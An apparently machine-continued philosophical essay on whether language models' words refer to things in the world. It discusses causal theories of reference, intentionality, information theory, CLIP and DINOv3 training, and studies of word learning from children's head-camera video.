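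### Names passed from speaker to speaker

In lectures in 1970, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name can refer to someone even if its user is wrong about who that person was and what he did. Somebody introduces the name, as at a baptism, and other people learn it and pass it on. A speaker today refers to the person who was given the name at the start of this chain.

Hilary Putnam made a similar case in 1975 for words that name kinds of things. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet Putnam thought the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for. He also admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from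 a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on people who could. On this view, which philosophers call externalism, what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply externalism to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They imagine that Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads a single sentence about him, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. It was actually Kurt Gödel who proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything about anybody. Luke has no more experience of Peano than the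 ants do, but according to Mandelkern and Linzen, his word refers to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

The usual argument against text is that a model receives only the forms of words, and that form alone can't fix what a word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that form alone can't fix reference, but they deny that a model receives only forms. Training text consists of words that people have used to refer to things, and the history of those uses can fix what the words refer to when a model uses them, even if the model has no access to that history. Nobody is sure where the English word "dog" came from, but speakers have applied it to dogs for centuries, and a child who learns it today can use it to refer to dogs without knowing the word's history.

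They conclude only that a model's "Peano" refers to Peano if the model belongs to a speech community whose use of the name goes back to him. They don't claim to have shown that it does belong to one. To make this seem less strange, they describe Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends his replies. If Izzy learned to write sensible messages, most people would probably accept that he was talking about Peano, or about the chamber when he asked to be let out. His case helps to argue against the view that reference requires seeing or touching things, but it is less helpful for understanding language models because he has a human brain and wants something when he asks to leave.

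### What the chain requires

Kripke himself said that a chain of causes isn't enough, because someone who hears a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. If he likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, the chain still goes back to the emperor, but he is now talking about the aardvark. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues on this basis that the history of a word can't replace a speaker's intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) adds that Luke's ignorance isn't a counterexample, since people can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature.

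Mandelkern and Linzen agree that some intention may be necessary, but they think it would have to be modest. Small children refer to things without thinking about reference or speech communities. At most, they have an implicit intention to use words as other people do. It is an open question whether a language model can have even that intention, and the answer depends on what intentions are. Training on pictures doesn't help to answer it, because a model without intentions would still lack them afterward.

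Ostertag's second objection doesn't depend on intentions. The history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since there was no XYZ on Earth, but it doesn't explain why the word refers to water and not to oxygen, since oxygen was also there whenever people used the word for water. Relying on experts doesn't easily solve this problem. One could say that "water" refers to whatever chemists apply it to in pure form, but a chemist who wants a warm water bath means something less pure than a chemist studying isotopes does.

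This is a good objection to the idea that history alone determines reference. But it doesn't favour pictures over text, since every photograph of a dog is also a photograph of a mammal and of some fur.

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, think that externalism works at best for a narrow class of words, mainly names and words for natural kinds. "Democracy" doesn't seem to go back to any object that somebody once named. "Here" refers to the speaker's location, and it isn't clear where a language model is. They also argue that people refer to things, by means of their minds and intentions, and that words don't refer by themselves. In their view, a model's summary of a physics paper can still be *about* electrons, in the sense that it has the same subject matter as if a person had written it. They keep this sense of "about" because without it nobody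 could say that a model's biography of Peano contained mistakes.

The restriction matters less for "dog" and "rain", which are close to Putnam's own examples. Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell out English sentences, which writes about historical figures as fluently as a model trained on Wikipedia. They consider it obvious whether this would matter philosophically, and presumably mean that it wouldn't. An externalist can agree that the model's "Peano" wouldn't refer to Peano, because the ants' pattern didn't come from anyone who had heard of him. The photographs would link the model directly to ants and sand, but "Peano" needs a link to Peano, even one as roundabout as Luke's. A direct link to whatever was in front of the camera can therefore be the wrong link for a word.

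### Names that a model invents

Language models also write sentences that nobody has written before, so they can't be copying those sentences whole from earlier text. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, try to explain how such sentences could still inherit their meaning. In their first example, a page falls into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet because it was copied from a page where it did. In the second, a program picks words at random from a library and copies them out. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole doesn't mean that he was, because the words came together by luck.

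A slightly better program replaces the name in a sentence from the library with another name. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if no one has ever thought it. The name and the rest of the sentence have different causal histories, but the program reliably preserves the structure that joins them. Lederman and Mahowald think that language models do something similar on a larger scale. They produce intelligible text because their training text was intelligible, and they would very probably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

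This also helps answer another of Baggio and Murphy's objections, that models work with word fragments with no history of their own. One tokenizer, for example, splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". But a photocopier works with specks of ink, which have no meaning either. Lederman and Mahowald's criterion is whether the process reliably passes on the larger pattern.

Their account has trouble with new names. They asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to choose a historical figure and state true facts about that person under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably no one had ever called him that, so the model can't have inherited this use. They also proposed a harder test,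 in which a model draws a new picture out of text characters, names its parts and then talks about them. They expected models to pass but hadn't established that any did.

Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the new name might borrow its meaning from some person's intentions.

- The people who rated the model's answers during training could have supplied the intention, but models without this training seem able to do the task well enough too.
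- The developers might have intended all the model's words to be meaningful, much as the maker of a thermometer intends all its readings to be temperatures. Then an identical model that another team had built only to measure the probability of sentences would write meaningless text, which seems odd.
- The user who wrote the request might have intended it, but the same request could have come from a program that strings words together at random.
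- Readers might supply the meaning, which Lederman and Mahowald consider the most promising suggestion. But readers can also make sense of a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand.

They conclude that it is simpler to suppose that the model itself intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. On the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if they best explain its behaviour, this is some evidence that language models have them. Many philosophers reject that view, and one transcript is a small sample of behaviour.

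For the claim about origin, the example shows that text can connect a model with a person through descriptions as well as through the person's name. Robespierre's arrest influenced what witnesses and historians wrote, and their writing influenced what the model wrote about Marion Starlight. That causal link exists even though the name wasn't passed down through it, just as a photograph can be linked to a dog whose name nobody knows. The link alone still doesn't explain why the new name refers to Robespierre.

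### Enriched uranium

Coelho Mollo and Millière use a more familiar case to argue that text can connect a language model to the world. Very few people have ever been near enriched uranium. The rest have heard about it from teachers, newspapers and films, often from people who had only heard about it themselves. Their worries are still about the uranium itself. If a long chain of testimony can connect people to uranium, Coelho Mollo and Millière see no reason why it couldn't also connect a language model, which only adds one more link to the chain.

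One might reply that people understand testimony about uranium only because they have seen and handled other things. A schoolgirl who reads that uranium is a heavy, silvery metal has already lifted heavy things and seen silvery metal, but a text model has no such experience to start from. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that many human representations don't depend on direct contact with the things they represent. That is true of how people represent uranium, but it doesn't show that testimony alone is enough. In their later blog post, they grant that a model's complete dependence on other people makes it substantially different from the biological case.

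*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that people born blind agree with sighted people in most respects about what animals look like, but differ on colour. They have touched and heard some animals, so their knowledge doesn't come from words alone. Still, the evidence suggests that language can convey a good deal about how things look, and that it conveys some features better than others.

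In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also stand between a model and the things in photographs, since people take the photographs. They add that a model might still have more direct access to some properties, such as shapes, because images are iconic throughout. Language is only occasionally iconic, as when the order of the verbs in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici" matches the order of events.

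The point about photographers is correct, but the two causal chains still differ, because a camera also records things the photographer never noticed. So people usually play a much larger part in producing a sentence than in producing a photograph.

### Hearing about rain

People play a larger part in producing sentences than in producing images, but Ruth Millikan thinks this difference matters less than it seems to. In *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000), she argues that understanding speech is a way of perceiving the world. Rain looks a certain way through a window and makes a certain sound on a roof. When it falls on English speakers, it may also make the sound "It's raining!" Someone who hears those words normally forms a belief about the rain, just as she would from hearing the drops, and she may hardly notice the words.

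Hearing the words differs from hearing the rain in some obvious ways. People lie and make mistakes, but Millikan points out that ordinary perception also goes wrong in unfavourable conditions. Speech often doesn't reveal where a thing is relative to the hearer, but neither does television. She also thinks people can acquire a concept of something entirely through language, as nearly everyone has done with Aristotle.

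Millikan thus goes further down Walton's slippery slope than Walton, who stopped short of descriptions. She treats the speaker's beliefs as one more stage in the process by which information about the rain reaches the hearer. If she is right, a model isn't disconnected from the things people write about merely because text depends on beliefs.

A language model doesn't necessarily perceive rain when it processes a sentence about rain. A person who hears the sentence uses it to find out about the rain, and may bring in the washing. A model might use the sentence only to predict the next word. But it might also use a photograph of rain only to predict its caption, so this difference between people and models doesn't distinguish text from images.

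### Five records of a street

The comparison so far has been between typical photographs and typical sentences. Suppose an archive contains five items related to the same street: a photograph of it, an eyewitness's account of an accident there, the log of an automatic weather station on a roof, a novel set in the street, and an architect's computer rendering of a building that has not been built yet.

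| Record | Depends on the actual scene | Depends on it through someone's beliefs | Iconic form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street photograph | strongly, in fine detail | hardly at all | yes |
| Eyewitness report | fairly strongly, in outline | yes | very little |
| Automatic weather log | strongly, but only for a few quantities | no | very little |
| Novel | not for its events, partly for its setting | yes, where it depends on the scene at all | very little |
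| Rendered image | not for the building, perhaps for its surroundings | usually, through the designer's beliefs | yes |

While James Joyce was finishing *Ulysses* in Paris, he wrote to his aunt in Dublin to ask whether an ordinary man could climb over the railings of 7 Eccles Street and drop down unhurt. Leopold Bloom, who does this in the book, is fictional, but the railings were real, and their height affected the novel through what Joyce and his aunt believed about them.

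The entries depend on the details of each example. If the architect had built her picture on a laser scan of the street, the neighbouring houses in it would depend on the real ones much as they would in a photograph. The weather log is slightly iconic, since its lines are in the same order as the readings, and it could quickly be graphed in a spreadsheet.

Of the five records, the photograph and the weather log have the same type of link with the world, because both depend on the scene without anyone's beliefs coming in. The photograph shares only its format with the rendered image of a building, which is closer to the novel because somebody made up the contents of both. The claim about origin is therefore wrong if it means that no image comes more directly from things than most text does. It is also wrong to claim that images as such come more directly from things than text does.

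### One observation and many witnesses

Even a truthful witness can't put more about a scene into her report than she took in. Information theory has an exact version of this, called the *data processing inequality*. Let S be the scene, O everything the witness observed of it, and R her report. If the scene affects the report only through what she observed, then

I(S; R) ≤ I(S; O),

where I again stands for mutual information.

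The proof is short. There are two ways to split the information about the scene that the observation and the report carry together:

I(S; O, R) = I(S; O) + I(S; R | O) = I(S; R) + I(S; O | R).

The witness's report (R) adds nothing about the scene (S) for someone who already knows everything she observed (O), so I(S; R | O) is zero. Therefore I(S; R) = I(S; O) − I(S; O | R). The last term can't be negative, so the report can't contain more information about the scene than her observations do.

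Suppose a van is equally likely to be white, silver, navy or black, so there are two bits of uncertainty about its colour. A witness at dusk can see only whether it is light or dark, so she gets one bit. If she always reports light vans as white and dark ones as black, her report sounds more precise but still carries only one bit, because a listener who hears "white" can't tell whether the van was white or silver. The phone software that drew an egret's eye had the same limit.

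Most reports lose far more than this. Xie and Alanwar cite estimates that speech conveys about 39 bits a second across a range of languages, while the human retina sends the brain roughly ten million bits a second. A witness describing a scene as she watched it would therefore pass on at most one bit for about every 250,000 that her eyes sent to her brain. Much of the lost detail would interest nobody, but she couldn't recover it later by writing more carefully.

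The inequality compares a report only with the observation behind it, not with a photograph that someone else took, so this argument for photographs is weaker than it seems. A training archive contains reports from many people, who together can know more than one camera recorded.

Suppose we want to know whether a traffic light was red or green when a van crossed, and both colours are equally likely beforehand. Glare sometimes hides the light in a photograph taken from down the street, so the photograph gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. Each witness is right only 70 per cent of the time. If the witnesses err independently, a majority vote among many of them is much more accurate than any one witness.

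| Evidence | Right answer | Information about the light |
|---|---|---|
| One witness | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| One photograph | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| Majority of 15 witnesses | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| Majority of 25 witnesses | 98% | 0.87 bits |

This works only if the witnesses are independent. If 25 people wrote about the accident after reading one woman's account, then by the same inequality their reports together would contain no more information about the light than she had observed. A thousand websites that reprint one news story count as one witness, as do a thousand copies of one photograph.

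Witnesses to a crash notice different things. One may smell the brakes, another may hear the driver shout, and a third may have seen the van go through a red light the day before. A photograph shows one side of the scene at one moment. Likewise, dog owners and vets have written that chocolate poisons dogs and that a dog's pregnancy lasts about nine weeks, which nobody could learn from a single photograph of a dog.

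An archive can also contain a billion photographs, taken from many angles and at many times. Some of them show the pigeons that nobody wrote about, while some sentences describe things that no camera could have recorded. Neither collection contains all the information in the other, and the data processing inequality doesn't determine which has more. The amount of information also doesn't determine what a word refers to. Luke's one sentence referred to Peano even though it contained very little information about him, some of it false.

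### Two lessons from parity

If text and images don't differ cleanly in how things in the world cause them, one possible lesson is that images add no new kind of link. Text can also be connected to things by a chain of causes, depend on what is in a scene, and even do so regardless of what anyone believes. Pictures would then give a model more links of the kinds it already had. A sceptic can accept this and add that none of these links has ever been enough for reference.

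The other lesson is that text already had a link to the world. If a photograph of a dog connects a model to dogs because dogs helped to cause the photograph, then by the same reasoning text about dogs does too, since dogs also helped to cause "Beware of the dog" signs and other writing about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw both lessons. The two are compatible, and which one seems more important depends on what the reader already expected of pictures and text.

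Photographs usually depend on what they depict regardless of what anyone believes, while sentences usually depend on their subjects through someone's beliefs. This makes photographs better evidence about pigeons and scars, and someone could resist both lessons by arguing that it also matters for reference. But people refer to Peano and enriched uranium through long chains of other people's beliefs, so reference doesn't seem to require a chain free of beliefs. A defender of pictures could still argue that at least some of a system's words need a more direct link to the world before its other words can borrow from them. The examples of Luke and the schoolgirl don't rule this out, since both had seen plenty of things before they began to read.

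Reference may also require more than a causal chain. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* accepts that inherited histories can explain how a model's words are connected to earlier human uses, but treats this as an incomplete account of reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière also require that training kept a model's internal state because of the information it carried. A model could fail that requirement whether it was trained on text or images.

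## What human-written captions contribute

A photograph of a dog can depend on the dog whatever anyone believes, but it doesn't contain the word "dog", so somebody had to add it. When a model learns to connect the word with such photographs, it relies on connections that people had already made. A sceptic can argue that the link between the word and dogs therefore belongs to those people and not to the model. To judge this objection, we need to know how training uses the captions.

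### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP is the best-known early case. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts from the web (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, many from Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each so that common subjects wouldn't crowd out the rest. At first they trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption. This was slow, because people write very different things about similar pictures, so they switched to the easier task of matching captions to pictures.

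Contrastive training repeats five steps.

1. Software draws a batch of N pictures with their captions.
2. One network turns each picture into an embedding, and another network does the same for each caption.
3. The software calculates the similarity sᵢⱼ between every picture i and every caption j. It is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. It combines the similarities into a single number, the loss, which is low if each picture is much more similar to its own caption than to the others.
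5. It adjusts both networks slightly to lower the loss, then draws another batch.

The loss has two halves. One measures how well the similarities pick out the right caption for each picture, and the other how well they pick out the right picture for each caption:

L₁ = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

L₂ = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ]

L = (L₁ + L₂)/2

The fractions are probabilities. The temperature, τ, controls how much a small difference in similarity changes them. In CLIP, τ started at 0.07, and training adjusted it.

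Suppose a batch has only three pairs, τ is 0.1, and the similarities are as follows.

| | "A dog in the park" | "A cat on the sofa" | "Rain in the street" | Probability of the right caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 72% |
| Cat photograph | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 87% |
| Street photograph | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 84% |
| Probability of the right photograph | 84% | 72% | 91% | |

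For the dog photograph, dividing by 0.1 gives 5, 4 and 1, whose exponentials are about 148.4, 54.6 and 2.7. The right caption's share is 148.4/205.7, or 72 per cent, and −log 0.72 is about 0.33. The other two photographs contribute 0.14 and 0.17, so L₁ is 0.21. The same calculation down the columns gives an L₂ of 0.20, and the loss is the average of L₁ and L₂. A model that assigned equal probability to all three captions would have a loss of log 3, or 1.10.

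The cat caption got 27 per cent of the dog photograph's probability and the rain caption got 1 per cent, so the next adjustment will mostly move the dog photograph toward its own caption and away from the cat caption. CLIP's batches had 32,768 pairs, so each picture had 32,767 wrong captions to move away from.

This calculation counts a match as right, without any reference to dogs, if the picture and the text were together on the web. They were together because somebody put them there.

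### Derived and original intentionality

According to the objection, CLIP's link between "dog" and dog pictures has only derived intentionality, like a shopping list. The marks on the list are about eggs because the shopper who wrote them was thinking of eggs. It seems that her thought can't in turn get its meaning from someone else's interpretation, because that person's thoughts would need an interpreter too, and so on. Many philosophers conclude that some states are about things without anyone interpreting them. John Haugeland called this *original* intentionality, and Searle called it intrinsic. In Searle's example, a thirsty man wants something to drink regardless of how anyone else interprets him.

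Searle would not have thought captions mattered much. He thought that running a program never gives a computer more than derived intentionality, and that limit would also apply to a model that learned from pictures alone.

Daniel Dennett denied that there are two kinds of intentionality. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he imagined a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. It enters a certain state whenever it detects one, and that state is about quarters because the owners use the machine to check for them. If they move the machine to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight triggers the same state, the state comes to be about that coin. Most people would agree that this is derived intentionality.

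Dennett then imagined someone who wants to spend centuries in a deep freeze and builds a robot to protect the freezer until he wakes. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans that its builder never thought of. Dennett argued that anyone who says the robot's goals are derived from its builder's should say something similar about people, because natural selection shaped them to protect and pass on their genes. On his view, human thoughts get their meaning from evolution, much as the coin detector's states get theirs from its owners.

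One can reply that the shopper's list gets its meaning from her thoughts, while natural selection has no thoughts. If evolution does make thoughts be about things, it must do so in some other way than a writer does. That seems right, but training could still do for a model what evolution did for people.

So the captions don't matter much on either view. For Searle, the model has only derived intentionality with or without them, and for Dennett, derived intentionality is the only kind there is. The objection about captions matters mainly to someone who thinks a machine could have original intentionality but that learning from human labels interferes with it.

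Such a person has to explain why labels don't get in the way for children. A girl has to learn the word "dog" from speakers, because she can't work it out just by looking at dogs, though the speakers needn't teach her deliberately. *Combining Unsupervised and Supervised Learning for Sample Efficient Continuous Language Grounding* describes one way she could learn the word, called cross-situational learning. Whenever she hears a word, she notes what it might refer to, and over time she keeps the candidates that recur. If she hears "dog" when a dog and a ball are in view, and again when a dog and a sofa are, the dog is the best guess.

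This doesn't remove every ambiguity. *Pragmatically Framed Cross-Situational Noun Learning Using Computational Reinforcement Models* describes the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of someone who points toward a rabbit in a field and says "Gavagai". The word might mean the rabbit, its colour or the field. Infants seem to narrow the options by attending to one thing at a time. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* reports from eye tracking during play that infants who heard an object's name tended to look at a single object instead of exploring many.

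A sceptic can say that the girl's case is different because she could tell dogs from balls before she knew what to call them. The speakers only gave her a name for something she could already pick out. CLIP began with random settings and got its pictures and words at the same time. If it can tell dogs from other things only because people had sorted the pictures by captioning them, those people gave it much more than a name.

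### Exchanging "dog" and "cat"

Suppose the developer swaps the words "dog" and "cat" in every caption and retrains CLIP from scratch, so that a photograph of a spaniel now has the caption "My cat chasing a stick". Suppose also that each word is a single token, and that the developer swaps the two tokens' starting embeddings and keeps everything else the same, including the order of the batches. Because the model receives a token only as a position in a list, every calculation in the second run matches the first. The picture network ends up with identical settings, and the only difference is that searching for "cat" now finds dogs.

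The result holds even for photographs of writing. A sign that reads "Beware of the dog" might now have a caption about a cat, and the model learns to match the painted word "dog" with "cat" in the caption, just as it might learn to match "chien" on a French sign with "dog".

Swapping the words "dog" and "cat" in the captions changes the names but not how the pictures are sorted. Similarly, a child whose parents had swapped the words would call spaniels "cats", and an English teacher would correct her, but she would be just as good at telling spaniels from Siamese cats.

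The sceptic is therefore right about the name. But the exchange doesn't show where the sorting came from, because pictures that shared a word before still share one afterward. If the developer instead replaced every word that distinguishes dogs from cats, including "spaniel" and "purring", with "pet", training would do much less to separate the two kinds of picture, and CLIP might no longer separate them reliably.

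The same worry applies to many systems trained only to classify pictures. As Manea and Libovický point out, ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database of English words, so a network that learns those categories already relies on language. The obvious way to test whether a model can sort pictures without this help is to train it without captions or labels.

### Pictures without captions

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *DINOv3*. Their software cuts two large pieces and eight small ones out of a photograph. A "student" network processes some of the pieces, a "teacher" network processes others, and training adjusts the student until its output matches the teacher's. One piece may show a dog's ear and another its tail, so the student matches the teacher better if it gives both pieces similar embeddings. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the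 student. The student also learns to predict the teacher's output for patches that are hidden from the student, and another part of the loss keeps the embeddings of different pictures spread out.

The researchers started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts and selected about 1.7 billion of them to cover a wide range of subjects. To test what a network had learned, they took a set of ImageNet pictures and gave each one the category of the labelled pictures with the most similar embeddings. After a shortened training run, this method was right 84.6 per cent of the time. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories would be right 0.1 per cent of the time.

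That score overstates what a network can do without words, because the researchers included pictures from ImageNet itself and others chosen to resemble existing research collections. But they also trained a network on the unselected Instagram pictures, and it scored 80.1 per cent. People had still influenced these pictures by choosing what to photograph and often centring the subject, such as a dog. However, the researchers used labels showing which pictures contained the same kind of thing only for the test.

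Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, made a more direct comparison. They trained some networks on two billion web pictures with captions, using CLIP's method, and others on the same pictures without captions, using the method of DINOv3's predecessor. They connected each network to the same language model and tested each combination on 16 sets of questions about pictures. These are the results for networks with two billion adjustable settings.

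| Training pictures | Average score | Score on charts and written text |
|---|---|---|
| All, with captions | 53.0 | 36.1 |
| All, without captions | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Only charts, tables and documents (1.3% of the total), without captions | 53.7 | 40.4 |

Networks with five billion parameters or more could beat CLIP's average when trained without captions, even when trained on all the pictures. Captions therefore weren't necessary for sorting pictures in ways that help answer questions.

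But these networks weren't as free of language as the title suggests. Many web pictures contain writing, as the third row of the table shows. People's words also helped select the pictures, because the collection followed CLIP's procedure of searching for text. And before the combined systems could answer questions, Fan and colleagues had to train them further on pictures with questions and answers. They acknowledge that a vision-only network can't name what is in a picture until someone adds language.

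Siméoni and colleagues added captions only after training the picture network. They kept that network fixed, put two new layers on top of it, and trained a text network to match captions to the result. The picture network could already group most dogs together, so the captions mainly attached a name to the group. This is close to the girl's situation, and it answers much of the sceptic's complaint about sorting. It doesn't establish that the network's state for such pictures was already *about* dogs, because a system can sort things into the right groups without representing them.

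### Words that children hear

Unlike captions, which are usually about a picture, parents' speech is mostly about the things around them. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, by Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024), used 61 hours of video from a camera on one young child's head. A picture network first learned from the video without any words. It then stayed almost entirely fixed while contrastive training matched video frames with transcripts of what people were saying at the time.

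The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures to choose from, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The model was right about 62 per cent of the time on 22 categories from the child's own surroundings, but only about 35 per cent of the time on 64 kinds of object photographed against a plain background. The second result is modest, but it means that the model could apply some of the words it had learned to new pictures.

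Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, extended the work to three children and more than 500 hours of video. Separate models for each child learned to match words with objects, and what they learned partly carried over to the other children's videos. Other researchers have changed the method. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, used software to find objects and track them briefly around each remark, which improved the score on the 22 categories by 2.6 percentage points. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes a model that learned words from a single pass through the recordings in their original order, which is closer to a child's experience.

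The largest study so far, *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), separates learning to sort pictures from learning to name what they show. It used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children, kept the picture network fixed, and trained the model only to connect words with that network's output. With a DINOv3 network, which had learned from about 1.7 billion internet pictures, the model chose the right picture in 81.6 per cent of trials on 60 common objects. With networks that had learned only from the children's videos, it did far worse, though still better than guessing.

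So the words could come from what people said near a child, but good results depended on sorting that came from elsewhere. Frank and colleagues assume that a child is awake for about 4,000 hours a year. At one new picture every waking second, she would need about 118 years to see 1.7 billion. Children must therefore acquire their sorting in some other way, perhaps partly by inheritance.

They also hear a lot of talk that doesn't help them learn names. Frank and colleagues had a commercial model judge whether each remark referred to something visible in its frame, and it found that about 10 per cent did. A comparison with human ratings suggested that the true figure was closer to 16 per cent. Most of the learning came from the few remarks the commercial model picked out. Training on those alone raised the score from 81.6 to 88.8 per cent, and removing them from the full collection lowered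 it sharply.

These remarks connect words with things because the speakers knew English and were talking about what they saw. The objection about names therefore applies to children as much as to models. But the comparison is limited, because children and models improve at different rates. One-year-olds know few of the 60 words despite more hours of experience than the models, and then learn very quickly over the following year. The models' scores rise much more gradually as they get more data.

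### Links between pictures and words inside a model

CLIP compares a finished picture embedding with a finished caption embedding. In a model that writes text about pictures, the picture has to affect the choice of each word. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, investigated how this happens in small models they trained from scratch.

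They started with transcripts of people talking with children, which included notes such as "takes book from mother". The researchers gave "book" in the notes and "book" in speech two unrelated tokens, so the model had to learn from the data that they belonged together. They then tested it with a note that the child had asked for a new book, followed by the child saying "I love this". In the comparison, the note mentioned a different thing, such as a toy. They measured how much more strongly the model expected the word "book" after the matching note:

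G = log [ P("book" | note mentions a book) / P("book" | note mentions something else) ]

The average of G over 100 nouns rose during training. At first, G was higher for words that often appeared in both notes and speech, but this relation weakened later while G kept rising. The model apparently learned more than which tokens tend to occur near each other.

Wu and colleagues traced the effect to certain attention heads, parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. These heads carried information from the word in the note to the point where the model predicted the spoken word. The researchers measured the model's surprisal, which is −log P for the right word. Late in training, switching off about seven of these heads raised surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of other heads left it at 4.76. If these are natural logarithms, the probability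 of the right word fell by more than half.

The researchers found similar heads when they replaced the notes with photographs, using an image network trained without captions. Switching off the most specialised heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.40, while switching off other heads raised it to 7.87. With both notes and photographs, part of the model's input affected its choice of word through a path they could identify and interrupt.

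They regard this as evidence that the model grounds words in Harnad's sense, which requires a causal link to things in the world. But the path they found begins at the note or the picture. It would work the same way if the researchers had swapped "dog" and "cat" in all the spoken text, or if every photograph had been a computer rendering of an imaginary book. Like the tests with sentences about eagles, it is evidence only of a link between representations.

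The link from pictures to words can also be narrow. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, tested whether seven vision-language models could use a picture to recall facts they associated with a name. For example, a model might be asked a question about Stonehenge by name, or shown a photograph of Stonehenge and asked the same question about "the place in the image". The researchers kept a question only if the model could identify the thing in the photograph and answer correctly when given both the photograph and the name. They also dropped questions it could answer from an uninformative picture, such as random pixels.

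The models answered 84.7 per cent of the questions correctly when given the name and 42.05 per cent when given the picture. The gap was widest for handwritten digits. The models were almost always right when given "5 + 17" as text, but averaged only 31.28 per cent when the 5 was in a picture, even though they could read the digit.

The selection of questions somewhat favours names, because it kept only those the model had already answered when given the name. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The models are also old, and a newer one might write down "Stonehenge" before answering, which would turn a question about a picture into one about a name. Still, the result suggests that these models had learned most of their facts from text and stored them in a way that made them easier to retrieve from a name than from a picture. The gap doesn't show that the picture wasn't about Stonehenge,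 since a person can also recognise an actor and fail to remember his films.

Captioned pictures might also improve how a model uses words when there is no picture. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) compared Meta's Llama language models with versions that could also process pictures. On text-only questions, the smaller model's score rose from 68.0 to 77.5 per cent and the larger one's from 78.8 to 85.5, with the biggest gains on questions about concrete things. The paper attributes these gains to visual grounding. But Meta said when it released these versions that it had added vision without changing the language model's own settings. If so, it is hard to see how the pictures could have improved text-only answers, and some other difference between the models or the tests may explain the higher scores.

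### Alt text and machine-written captions

Many large collections of captioned pictures rely on alt text, a short description that the maker of a web page can attach to a picture for people who can't see it. Some alt text describes the picture well, but a shop might write "Free delivery on all leads" and a family might write "Rex on his last birthday". Other web text has similar problems. Radford and colleagues found that only about 15 million photographs in an existing collection of 100 million had a title or description in ordinary English. Many of the others had file names or camera settings instead.

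Developers therefore discard many pairs. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) notes that the makers of LAION-2B, a collection of two billion pairs, filtered it with CLIP. A model's score thus determined which pairs stayed in, even if people wrote the captions.

More recently, developers have also had models write captions. OpenAI reported that 95 per cent of the captions it used to train DALL-E 3, an image generator from 2023, were machine-written. Even research on children's learning has used them. BabyVLM, a model trained on head-camera video, also learned from artificial captions in the style of speech to children.

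The two kinds of caption affect the objection differently. "Rex on his last birthday" includes information that the photograph can't show, which the family could supply because they knew the dog. They contribute much more than a name for a group of pictures. This makes the model more dependent on people, but it also connects the caption with Rex through testimony, as other text is connected with the things it describes.

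When a model writes "A brown dog lying on a rug", nobody has judged that the picture shows a dog, so the objection that a person paired the picture with the word no longer applies. The caption depends on the dog through a camera and a program, much like the weather station's log. But the captioning model ultimately got the word "dog" from captions that people wrote, just as a child might learn a word from an older brother who learned it from their parents. If someone had swapped "dog" and "cat" in the human-written captions, the machine-written ones would contain the same swap.

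A machine-written caption also contributes less information about the scene than a human-written one. A captioning model that receives only the picture can add names and general knowledge it learned earlier, but nothing about the scene beyond what the picture contains. Some developers also give the model the original alt text, which lets it keep Rex's name.

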